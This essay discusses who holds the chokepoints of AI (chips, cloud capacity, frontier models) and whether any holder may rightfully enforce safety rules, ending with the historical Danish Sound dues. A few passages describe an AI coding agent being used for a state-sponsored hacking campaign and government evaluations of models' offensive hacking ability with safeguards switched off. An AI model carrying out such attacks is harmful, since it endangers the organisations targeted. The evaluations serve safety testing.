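# Who should control access to the chokepoints of AI: chips, cloud capacity and models

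## What the chokepoints of AI are and who holds them

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on a few companies that train the models, a few that own the data centres that run them, and one Dutch company that is the only maker of a machine used in one step of chip production. These companies and the governments with authority over them can decide who gets advanced AI, and they have begun to do so. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and in June 2026 it issued an order that led the American developer Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for all customers worldwide. Some researchers want to use the same power to enforce safety rules. People still disagree about whether a company, a group of companies or a state can rightfully hold it for that purpose, and about who is entitled to object.

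The term "chokepoint" comes from shipping. *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* (Wood, 2026) applies it to any point of passage or dependency so concentrated that a whole system has to go through it, and where a disruption spreads well beyond the place or industry in which it started. A familiar example is the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's petroleum consumption in 2023. Wood also warns against stretching the term. A shortage of skilled workers can slow an industry badly, but it usually has no single node whose failure would block everything else. A chokepoint therefore needs users who cannot readily go around it and one or a few holders, meaning those who can close it, whether or not they have the right to.

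### From a question back to the mine

When an office worker in Lisbon types a question into a chatbot, her own computer does almost none of the work. The question goes to a frontier model, one of the most capable available, and the company that developed the model is the first holder of a chokepoint. That company is almost certainly American or Chinese. All fifty top-ranked general-purpose models come from those two countries, according to an April 2026 index by the Center for a New American Security, cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The American developers include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the Chinese ones include Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

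The model runs in a data centre, often one that the developer rents. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google lead the rental market, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent also rent out AI computing at scale. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, found that in October 2023 these six companies had AI chips in 101 "cloud regions" (clusters of linked data centres), 49 of them in the United States or China. Only the United States and the Netherlands had regions with the H100, the best chip then on sale. The count is three years old and ignores how many chips each region held, but the index of April 2026 also shows concentration, with the United States and China controlling about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI.

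When someone in Lisbon asks an AI model a question, it can fall under three foreign governments: those of the country where the data centre stands, the cloud company's home country and the developer's home country. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that the state hosting the data centre is in a better position than a state trying to enforce its laws from abroad, because it can send inspectors or cut the power.

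Data centres contain AI accelerators, chips built to do the enormous number of simple calculations that a model requires. Nvidia leads in designing and selling them, though Google also designs its own. Because Nvidia is an American company, the United States has jurisdiction over the most important seller. However, Nvidia does not manufacture the chips, and the supply chain extends to Asia.

Each accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies make it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix took 50% of the revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to the rounded estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment bank Bernstein, using Korean export statistics, put its third-quarter revenue at $8.7 billion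 and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion, as Kwon (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. The order hardly matters to a government that wants to control the supply, because South Korea has jurisdiction over two of the companies and the United States over the third.

The processor itself comes from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design. TSMC had a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%, according to TrendForce figures in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That market includes chips for phones and televisions, so the figure understates the concentration in AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) states that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and also dominates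 the packaging step that joins processor and memory, where no rival comes close in scale or yield. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who heard TSMC assert its bargaining power more and more openly on its October earnings call.

Taiwan has jurisdiction over TSMC, but some of the company's factories are now under other governments' jurisdiction. TSMC makes chips in Arizona, in Kumamoto in Japan and in Nanjing in China, and plans to start in Dresden in 2027. The Arizona site should start mass-producing more advanced 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, according to UA.News' *TSMC отримала рекордні 5,1 млрд доларів субсидій*, which relays a Taipei Times report.

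TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, so the Netherlands has jurisdiction. Wood names China as the holder of another chokepoint, critical minerals, because it dominates their processing and could withhold them. No government controls the whole chain. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that even the United States and China rely on foreign lithography and Taiwanese factories.

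### Why anyone can govern computing power

Training a model takes data, algorithms and compute, which is processing power that a developer owns as chips or rents from a data centre. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to take away. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to control. It is detectable, because frontier training requires tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that can be withheld. It is quantifiable, so a rule can set a threshold, as the European Union's AI Act does by putting extra duties on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Its supply chain is also concentrated, which makes compute easier to detect and withhold.

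Detectability is the weakest of these. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how enforcement would hold up as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks. They find that monitoring known facilities and tracking new chips would continue to work, at growing cost, but that finding hidden facilities would fail first, because a small data centre looks like any other building. Their analysis leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, so if anything it overstates how well enforcement would work.

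A holder's power also depends heavily on what it is withholding. An ordinary sale ends a seller's control over a chip, though some people have proposed chips with remote kill-switches or expiring licences. The seller can still threaten to withhold the next generation, and that threat has some force because AI hardware dates quickly.

Chips rented through the cloud stay in the provider's data center, so the provider can cut off a customer's access. It can also see how many chips the customer uses, of what type and when. Heim and colleagues note that this is often enough to tell whether the customer is training a model or running one for users, because serving users requires constant internet traffic and training mostly doesn't.

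Access to a hosted model is even easier to cut off, because the user has only a connection, which the developer can end in minutes. When Anthropic disabled its models in June 2026, businesses that had built them into their work had to stop mid-task, and customers who had bought access through the big cloud platforms lost it at the same time.

By contrast, once a developer posts a model's weights for download, neither the developer nor its government can get the copies back. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it. Mistakes are therefore much harder to undo at some layers than at others. A developer that wrongly cuts off a customer can restore the service next week, but a government can't undo a chip shipment it wrongly approved, nor can a developer take back a model it wrongly published.

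### Cutting off and watching

Those who hold a chokepoint can use it to monitor others as well as to deny them access. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how states at the hubs of global networks turn their position into coercive power, which they called weaponized interdependence. Such a state can cut an adversary off from the network (the chokepoint effect) or leave it connected and monitor what passes through (the panopticon effect, named after a prison design in which one guard can see into every cell). Farrell and Newman wrote about financial messaging and internet infrastructure. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the idea to AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud services behind them.

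The June 2026 order is an example of a chokepoint being closed. A chokepoint can also be used to watch users. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, with the model doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a small number of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic said with high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. This is the company's own account, but it shows how much a developer can learn about users who run their work through its servers.

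Farrell and Newman's account doesn't fit perfectly, because they wrote about states and in this case a private company did the watching. A government sees what the company sees only if the company shares it or the law compels the company to. The power to cut users off also interferes with the power to watch them. A user whom the holder cuts off will look for another supplier, and the holder can then no longer see what that user does. The holder has neither power over a model with published weights, because the model runs on somebody else's machine.

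### How long the concentration will last

Users who are denied a technology, or might be, have a reason to build their own. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that AI chips are heading the same way and that any single point of control will fail, but the evidence for this is uneven.

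Smuggling is the hardest part to measure. Chatham House calls it reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore as alleged transit points, but gives no count. The closest substitute is the number of chips that have not been traced to an owner. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company and attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of these may be held legally, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner, so many smuggled chips could be among them.

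Chinese chip manufacturing has made less progress than is often suggested. China's three large contract chipmakers together had about 8.5% of the world market in the second quarter of 2026, down from a high of about 9.7% in 2022, according to a Taiwanese diplomat's reading of TrendForce data in UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). Revenue share can understate a company's growth when the whole market is booming, though. SMIC's sales rose 20% that quarter, but its share barely moved because TSMC, which is much larger, was also growing fast. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) reports that China's CXMT held 9% of the market for ordinary memory in the third quarter. Counterpoint Research, which compiled the data, thinks that share could shrink as Korean makers start to supply the newest high-bandwidth memory.

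Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are a more serious leak. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and British and American government testers compared its hacking ability with that of the best closed models. One test was a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to get through. Kimi K3 finished it once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times in ten. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged twenty. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have seen the full gap. No government can switch Kimi K3 off, and a model that succeeds one time in ten is still useful to an attacker who can keep trying.

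Better algorithms also halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to a 2024 estimate that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. At that rate, the requirement falls to less than a twentieth in three years. They reckon that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could be trained for single-digit millions in 2026.

Chatham House takes this sort of progress, and the success of DeepSeek's cheap models in particular, as a sign that the chokepoint is disappearing. That conclusion seems premature. Chatham House itself concedes that export controls limit the compute available to Chinese companies, and the leading companies can use better algorithms too. Heim and colleagues make a more useful distinction between relative and absolute capability. As long as more compute still buys a better model, the best models will come from the few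 companies with the most compute, and whoever controls the compute can govern those few. But any fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach every year, until almost anyone can reach it. Some dangerous abilities may never have needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a hundredth as much as GPT-4.

Control over chip manufacturing looks likely to last for some years, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret factories for frontier chips infeasible for now. But if a holder is worried about a specific ability that people could misuse, controlling chips mostly just delays its spread.

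Being able to close a chokepoint is different from having the right to, and market shares don't show who has that right. TSMC reached a 72.5% market share by being better at making chips than its competitors, but that is no reason to let it choose who may train a model. The same holds for governments. A Chinese chipmaker that wants ASML's machines has to reckon with Dutch law because ASML is headquartered in the Netherlands, but that fact alone gives the chipmaker no reason to think a refusal justified. The power to close a chokepoint also works equally well for any purpose. The controls that could stop a reckless training run could also, as Heim and colleagues warn, infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes.

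## What would give anyone the right to control access

Arguments about chokepoints often conflate three questions. The first is how the holder gained control, whether by geography, invention, purchase, seizure or treaty. The second is how the holder uses that control. The third is who has standing, meaning who is entitled to enforce a rule at the chokepoint and who is entitled to challenge it. A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. For example, a passer-by may be right that a car is breaking the speed limit but have no authority to fine the driver.

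Acquiring a chokepoint honestly does not by itself give its owner the right to rule the buyers who depend on it. An owner can normally choose its customers, although competition law sometimes limits that choice when buyers have nowhere else to go. But a chip company that sells only to buyers who admit safety inspectors is doing more than that. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines ruling as making rules and trying to secure compliance by penalizing disobedience or rewarding obedience. A conditional sale at a chokepoint fits this definition.

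Buchanan and Keohane also distinguish two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it really has that right. The normative sense is the one that matters here. Normative legitimacy gives people a reason to comply that doesn't depend on what they think of a particular rule. For example, club members who agreed to follow the rules have a reason to follow even one they think is silly. A developer that accepts a supplier's conditions only because it needs the product has no such reason, and will stop complying once it finds another supplier.

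### The argument for a safety enforcer

Four premises make the case for letting a holder enforce safety rules:

1. Some AI development risks grave harm, and the harm would cross borders.
2. No competent authority is acting to prevent it.
3. The holder of a chokepoint can prevent it by denying access.
4. Anyone who can prevent a grave harm to others, when no competent authority will, may do so.

Therefore the holder may deny access to those who refuse the safety rules.

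The fourth premise has a long history. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke imagined people living without a government, in what he called the state of nature. A moral law still forbids them to harm one another, and Locke concluded that everyone has the right to enforce it, since it would be useless if nobody did. He expected readers to find this strange, so he asked them by what right a king punishes a foreigner. The foreigner never accepted the king's laws, so the king can have no more power over him than any private person has. Locke also thought that independent rulers are in the state of nature with one another, even if they have signed treaties, because people leave it only by agreeing to form a single political community. On this view, the Netherlands would not need anyone's permission to stop a foreign chipmaker from endangering the world.

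Locke lets an enforcer do only what serves restraint and reparation, in proportion to the offence. Because nobody in the state of nature ranks above anybody else, anything one person may do, everyone may do. If the United States may withhold chips from a Chinese developer it considers reckless, China may withhold refined minerals from an American one on the same grounds. Locke was also writing mainly about offenders, whereas a chip embargo falls on people who have done nothing yet. He does let people restrain things that endanger mankind, which might justify stopping a reckless training run but would hardly justify restricting everything a country buys.

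Locke's argument shows at most that the holder may act. It gives a developer seeking access no reason to obey rather than look for a way around. In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority earns obedience by serving those who obey it. *The Service Conception* sets out two of the conditions an authority must meet. Under the "normal justification thesis", people must conform better to the reasons they already have by following the authority than by not following it. Under the "independence condition", getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself. A pharmacist advising a patient on dosage meets both conditions. A pharmacist choosing the patient's husband would fail the second, even if the choice were a good one, because it is more important that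 she decide for herself.

A safety enforcer could meet both conditions too. Every developer already has reason not to cause a catastrophe, but it may misjudge the danger because it lacks test results that others have, or because it is afraid of falling behind. If an enforcer's rules correct for that, the developer does better by following them. The resulting authority is narrow, though. It covers dangerous training runs, but not a developer's prices or its government's foreign policy.

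One objection to the first premise is that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, answer with the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing prevention when delay could have irreversible consequences. They argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact scope. Even if they are right, the duty falls on states, and the American government's duty to regulate gives an American chip company no authority of its own.

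### Judging the risk, and judging one's rivals

Someone still has to decide which risks are serious enough to act on, and a holder will usually decide for itself. In a 2022 survey that Druzin and colleagues cite, more than a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't help a chip seller identify which customer is about to do something dangerous. Raz's theory also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this condition as part of the theory in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. In practice, though, it is hard to do without at a chokepoint, because a developer refused on secret evidence can't tell superior judgement from commercial spite.

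The second premise, that no competent authority is acting, is weaker within a country than between countries. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, defended restraint in AI development in a 2026 essay. He thinks domestic regulation is the natural remedy when private companies race each other, because solving such coordination problems is a basic function of the state. No body plays that role between states. A company that imposes its own rules at home, where a legislature could act, therefore needs a better excuse than a state facing a foreign danger.

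Even between rival states, coercion may be less necessary than the argument assumes. Carlsmith imagines two countries that could build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The chance of human extinction is 50% if the first country builds it, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, the first country has a strong reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk by 40 percentage points, so holding back can be the better choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a situation in which each side will cooperate as long as it expects the other to. Carlsmith concedes that a leader who doesn't believe in the danger would rush anyway. Where leaders do believe in it, reassurance might achieve what an embargo is meant to achieve, but a country undermines that reassurance if it cuts off its rival's chips while training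 its own models.

The word "prevent" in the third premise is too strong, because better algorithms mean that denying access usually only delays a developer. Carlsmith calculates that if the leader paused, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause, and he thinks a large coalition that governed compute could be reasonably confident of gaining at least a few years, which would be the most valuable for safety research.

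Delay also does harm, because people keep dying and other dangers continue while everyone waits for whatever benefits safe AI would bring. Carlsmith assumes that, from causes other than AI, the average person has a 0.75% chance of dying each year and there is a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends or permanently ruins civilisation. On those assumptions, another year's pause is justified if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a pause would easily achieve that for some years, though perhaps not for decades. The figures are rough, but the harm from delay means that an enforcer needs conditions for granting access as well as for refusing it. If it never states what would lift its embargo, it is hard to believe that its purpose is safety.

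That leaves the fourth premise, that being able to help gives someone permission to rule. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which is assigning a duty to an institution just because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. The safety enforcer claims a permission rather than a duty, but the reasoning has a similar gap. A bystander may pull a child out of a pond, but that doesn't entitle the bystander to set the rules for everybody who swims there. Most proposals for AI chokepoints involve a standing regime, which is much harder to justify than a single emergency act.

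Good aims don't give anyone the right to control access. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, separates alignment, which is about whether a system is safe and pursues the right objectives, from the question of what gives anyone the right to set those objectives. He uses legitimacy in the sociological sense, and his evidence comes from social media. The platforms gave far more people the means to speak, yet the public came to doubt that a handful of companies should set the rules for speech. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions, can make its moderation less arbitrary but can't justify Meta having that power in the first place. *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* makes a related criticism of Raz, arguing that his normal justification thesis doesn't capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. If so, an enforcer might understand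 AI risk better than an elected parliament and still have no right to overrule it.

The right to control access is harder to justify when the enforcer competes with the people it judges. Locke admitted that people who judge their own cases favour themselves and their friends, and that resentment makes them punish others too harshly. A developer that can cut off a rival's chips would profit from finding the rival unsafe. The developer might be sincere, but that is little reassurance, because people easily believe what benefits them. Carlsmith's model for domestic regulation avoids this problem by having a developer submit its safety case to a neutral third party outside the race, which approves or refuses the next step.

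A company that judges its competitors can also be accused of hypocrisy. Philosophers of blame often hold that hypocrites lose the standing to condemn others for what they do themselves. R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that hypocritical blame violates the equality of persons, because the hypocrite exposes others to criticism while shielding himself from it. A developer that demands that its rivals halt while it trains a larger model looks like a clear case of hypocrisy.

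The defence is that someone can lose the standing to blame without losing the standing to prevent. A drunk man may have no right to lecture his friend about drinking, but he does nothing wrong by hiding the friend's car keys. If a training run could kill millions, the people it would have killed won't care whether the person who stopped it was consistent. This defence works for a single clear danger but less well for a regime, because a regime's hypocrisy is evidence about its purpose. Buchanan and Keohane say that a pattern of egregious disparity between an institution's stated goals and its conduct puts its legitimacy in serious question. One of their examples is the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s, which relaxed its lending standards for countries with rich and powerful patrons. That gives observers reason to doubt that the standards served the purpose the Fund claimed.

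### Power that others cannot check

The political philosopher Philip Pettit would object to even an honest, competent and consistent enforcer if nobody could control it. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argued that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does, as with a slave whose master is kind. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* (2025) gives a modern example. Elon Musk has said that Ukraine's entire front line would collapse if he turned off Starlink, his satellite internet service. He has power over Ukraine even if he never turns it off, and a government that has to keep a supplier's goodwill will be careful about what it says.

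Pettit counted interference as domination only when it is arbitrary, and it stops being arbitrary when the people subject to it can contest it and force it to take account of their interests. This supports some safety rules. A chokepoint holder has its power whether or not it acts on safety, and it dominates its customers less if it commits itself to published rules and outside review than if it keeps complete discretion. The objection is strongest against an enforcer that asks to be trusted instead of accepting such limits.

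AI researchers have argued about an extreme form of this under the name "pivotal acts". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, used the term for one drastic step that would keep anyone else from building a catastrophic system. His stand-in example was destroying the world's AI chips. In 2022 another researcher, Andrew Critch, argued that developers should not plan such an act on their own. He objected that even planning to shut down competitors by force gives them and their governments good reason to fear the developer, and that frightened competitors rush and hide their work. He wanted developers to show the outside world the dangers and leave the control of hardware to a process with many parties.

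One objection is that the many parties may never agree, or may agree too late. Carlsmith argues that anyone who accepts that humanity might need restraint to survive, yet opposes all restraint, is in effect planning to die. This is a reason to prepare the means to restrain development, but it doesn't show that one company should use them alone. Acting alone is justified only if the actor is right about the danger and also right that nothing else will work and that intervening won't start something worse. The people most eager to act are poorly placed to check any of these. Closing a chokepoint is less drastic than destroying chips, and its holder can often reopen it, but a secret plan to close one would still do much of the damage to trust that Critch describes.

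Heavy control of computing power could also cause a lasting catastrophe. AI chips are a general-purpose technology, so controlling them closely means controlling their users closely. Supporters of control often compare the chips to uranium, which governments have controlled for decades. But uranium has two main large-scale uses, bombs and electricity, and a government can supervise power stations without watching everyone who uses electricity. Whoever controlled the chips would hold enormous power, and in a period when democracies are weakening, they might use it to make their rule permanent. Permanent tyranny could be worse than the risk the controls were meant to reduce.

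This objection is strong against severe controls, such as supervising every data centre, but weak against mild ones, such as requiring chip sellers to know who their customers are. Carlsmith names the concentration of power as one of his central worries. He thinks policing algorithmic research, which needs no conspicuous factories, would require much scarier surveillance than governing compute would. He also points out that unrestrained development can concentrate power in a few companies or governments, and that a slower pace might give societies time to build checks. So the comparison has to be between particular regimes, including one with no controls.

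Carlsmith thinks a lot depends on whether the body that decides if development may proceed also builds the technology. The American aviation regulator certifies planes without making any. That separation is difficult between countries, because the United States might have to show its most valuable technical secrets to an international body with Chinese staff to get its next model approved, and it would expect them to leak. A single dominant country could avoid this problem by imposing restraint on everybody else, but Carlsmith fears the abuse of that arrangement most. Locke preferred the state of nature to absolute monarchy for the same reason. He wrote that if the trouble with the state of nature is that everyone judges his own case, an absolute monarch does so too, and nobody can question him.

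### Those who go without

The objections so far mostly concern developers and their governments. *Silicon Borders* looks at everyone else, especially poorer countries that lose access because of a dispute between Washington and Beijing. It offers three arguments, each from a different philosopher.

Aaron James argues that international trade is a cooperative practice meant to benefit everyone who takes part, so its rules must give every participant fair gains. Strict intellectual property rules may be fair between rich countries but unfair to poor ones, which mostly pay to use other countries' intellectual property. Chip controls can be unfair in the same way. A safety enforcer could rightly answer that nobody is entitled to a share of the gains from recklessness, but a ministry that wants to predict crop failures isn't being reckless. James's argument therefore allows a rule against dangerous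 training but counts against a rule that sorts buyers by country.

The second argument draws on Laura Valentini, who holds that global economic systems are coercive and that coercion beyond a certain point is incompatible with equal respect for persons. Refusing to sell somebody a chip looks more like coercion when there is only one seller and it attaches conditions to the sale than when a baker turns away a customer who can buy bread elsewhere. *Global Justice in a Globalizing World* argues that the coercive global order must ensure that everyone can secure basic capacities, which require things like food, water, education and health care. On that standard, a country has no claim to the newest model as such, but it gains one if its hospitals and schools come to depend on AI, and the claim gets stronger as that dependence grows.

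The last argument, from Charles Beitz, is that essential resources should be distributed fairly where economies depend on one another. *Silicon Borders* treats computing power and frontier models as increasingly similar to energy, water or trade routes. The analogy is imperfect because somebody paid to create each frontier model, and might not have if others could simply claim a share. Still, the essay argues that AI infrastructure tends towards natural monopoly because it costs a great deal to build and very little to serve one more user. If that is right, most countries can't solve the problem of access by building their own.

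The Cairo Review essay also gives the security case for controls, which is that they keep military uses of AI away from adversaries and that a lead of a few years gives the United States time to develop AI carefully. It doubts that this case "balances" the claims of justice, since some of those claims may be strict requirements rather than interests to be weighed. That seems too quick when the danger is a catastrophe, because the people it would kill have claims of justice too. The essay's practical objections are better. The controls may not work, companies tend to restrict more than the law demands, and governments can turn powers granted for security to protectionism or surveillance. The essay recommends that governments keep some controls, but confine them to truly strategic technologies and audit whether security is the real motive.

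### Five tests

These arguments show what a chokepoint holder would have to do to earn the right to enforce safety rules, not that it may never enforce them. Buchanan and Keohane are the most useful starting point because they looked for standards that people could share while disagreeing about justice. They reject the view that an institution is legitimate just because states lawfully agreed to it. Many states abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on, and a weak state with no workable alternative to joining an institution hasn't freely consented. They also reject global democracy as a requirement, since there is no global public to exercise it.

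They propose a combination of standards instead. An institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. It should not persist in serious injustice, it should provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and its conduct should match its professed aims. It should also give outsiders the information they need to check all this and to argue about whom it answers to.

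They designed these standards for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, whose major actions need the consent of states. Keohane later adapted them to places with neither strong government nor a genuine democratic public, and AI chokepoints operate in roughly those conditions. Applying the standards to one company or one government takes them further from their original purpose. The five tests below combine these standards with the arguments of Locke, Raz, Abiri and the others, none of whom gives the list in this form.

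1. Authorisation: has anyone entitled to speak for the people affected given the holder this power? The test combines Buchanan and Keohane's democratic consent with Abiri's demand for rules that a political community has recognisably made. A national law can authorise a holder at home, but it gives foreigners much less reason to accept the result.
2. Safety purpose: does the control address a serious danger, have a reasonable chance of reducing it, and go no further and last no longer than that requires? Locke's proportionality and Carlsmith's conditions for saying yes both belong here. So does Buchanan and Keohane's question of whether a feasible alternative would do significantly better.
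3. Equal application: does the rule bind the holder and its friends as it binds everyone else? Equal rules can still produce unequal results, since a rule on very large training runs affects only those who can afford them. The test rules out exemptions that have nothing to do with danger.
4. Reasons with appeal: does the holder tell those it refuses why, in terms they can check, and can they take the decision to somebody else? Abiri asks for an impartial second look with real remedies.
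5. Accountability: can outsiders make the holder pay for breaking its own rules? Buchanan and Keohane require standards, information and the ability to impose sanctions. They add that the right people must have that ability. The World Bank was highly accountable, but to its biggest donors.

An appeal corrects one decision, whereas accountability gives the holder of a chokepoint a reason not to keep making bad ones. How the holder acquired the chokepoint is judged as part of authorisation, not as a separate test. A treaty counts somewhat in the holder's favour, and a seizure counts against it.

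A holder doesn't have to pass all five. In Buchanan and Keohane's view, the more of their main standards an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim. They also allow that in extraordinary circumstances an institution might fail one or two and still be legitimate, if there is no workable alternative, having no institution would be bad enough, and there is reason to believe it can and will correct the fault. An AI emergency could meet those conditions, but a holder that has called the situation an emergency for four years is no longer asking for an exception for extraordinary circumstances. Missing information also counts against the holder. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that won't open its records to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car.

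An invented company shows how the tests work. Valmer, based in a small democracy, makes the only pumps that can cool the largest AI data centres. The pumps need servicing every few months, so Valmer can shut down a data centre by refusing to service them. It announces that it will service only those data centres whose owners let its inspectors examine every training run above a certain size. It exempts its own laboratory, which trains frontier models. It stops serving a foreign developer that refuses inspection, and a foreign hospital network that trains no models but won't sign the inspection contract.

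Valmer's parliament has authorised this by law, but nobody has asked the countries where the developer and the hospitals are. The rule on large training runs has a plausible safety purpose, but cutting off the hospitals does not. The exemption for Valmer's own laboratory fails the test of equal application and makes the other restrictions look like a way to slow down competitors. Valmer does send the developer a letter stating the threshold and the reason for the refusal, but appeals go to Valmer's own board. Its parliament can fine it, which makes it accountable to voters, but those voters may be happy to see a foreign rival in trouble.

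Valmer could fix most of this. It could submit its laboratory to the same inspections, have an independent body carry them out, exempt data centres that train nothing, and send appeals to a panel that includes members from the countries it supplies. It could also publish the inspection results so that researchers anywhere can criticise them, and sign an agreement that lets foreign customers claim damages. It would then have a respectable claim to enforce the rule, even against a developer that thinks the threshold is too low.

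Suppose Valmer learns on a Friday that a customer will start a dangerous run on Monday, and the panel can't meet for three weeks. Valmer could reasonably refuse to service the pumps that weekend, publicly announce the refusal and its reasons, and let the panel review the decision afterwards. If the panel finds there was no danger, Valmer should pay the customer for the lost weeks. Parliament couldn't waive that debt on the customer's behalf. Locke thought that anybody may punish an offender, but only the injured party can give up the claim to compensation.

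## States that charged for passage: the Danish Sound and the Strait of Hormuz

Denmark controlled a chokepoint for more than four hundred years and used it mostly to raise money. The Sound (in Danish, Øresund) is the narrow strait between Denmark and present-day Sweden, and was the usual route for ships sailing between the North Sea and the Baltic. In 1429 King Eric of Pomerania began charging foreign ships to use it, and Danish kings kept doing so until 1857. In 2026, during a war, Iran began charging ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Both straits are natural waterways, and both countries said they were providing a service.

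### How the Sound Dues worked

Every foreign ship had to stop at Helsingør, at the narrowest part of the Sound, even if it had no business in Denmark. A captain who sailed on risked cannon fire from Helsingør and from Helsingborg on the opposite shore, which was Danish until 1658. Two other Danish straits led to the Baltic, so the crown charged there too, and at times it banned foreign ships from them.

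In 1567 the Danish crown replaced the old toll with a tax of 1 to 2% on the value of the cargo, which tripled the revenue. Unloading every ship to inspect its cargo was impractical, so officials asked each captain what his cargo was worth. To discourage captains from understating the value, the king reserved the right to buy the cargo at the declared price.

If a cargo is worth 10,000 dalers and the tax is 2%, an honest captain pays 200 dalers. If he declares only 6,000, he pays 120 and saves 80. But if the king then buys the cargo at the declared price, its owner loses 4,000 dalers. Since 2% of 4,000 is 80, cheating is profitable on average only if the chance of the king buying is below 2%. This threshold equals the tax rate however much the captain under-declares, so the king had to buy only about one under-declared cargo in fifty to remove the gain from lying. His officials needed some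 idea of market prices to identify those cargoes.

Traffic through the Sound grew from 795 ships in 1479 to 5,400 in 1583, and in the 16th and 17th centuries the dues made up as much as two thirds of the Danish state's income. Control of a chokepoint can weaken accountability at home as well as abroad. The dues made the king less dependent on his council and nobles because he had less need to ask his own subjects for taxes.

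Danish governments defended the dues as an ancient custom that other states had recognised in treaties, and as payment for the lights and buoys that kept ships off the rocks. Custom is a weak argument, since captains had mostly paid because of Danish guns. The treaties are better evidence of consent, but some resulted from wars. Sweden won an exemption in 1645, after a war fought partly over the dues, and lost it in 1720 after losing another war, so whether Swedish captains paid was unrelated to what their ships cost Denmark.

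The Sound dues paid for lights and buoys that helped ships navigate, but they also raised a great deal of money for the Danish monarchy. Because the dues taxed cargo by value, a ship full of silk paid far more than a ship full of grain, even though both needed the same lights and buoys.

### How the shipping nations bought Denmark out

The United States had accepted the dues in an 1826 treaty with Denmark. In 1855 President Franklin Pierce gave notice that the United States would end the treaty and stop paying. He denied that Denmark had any right to tax ships for using a natural strait, and he refused to join a conference at which Denmark hoped to sell that right. But he was willing to help pay to keep the strait safe for navigation.

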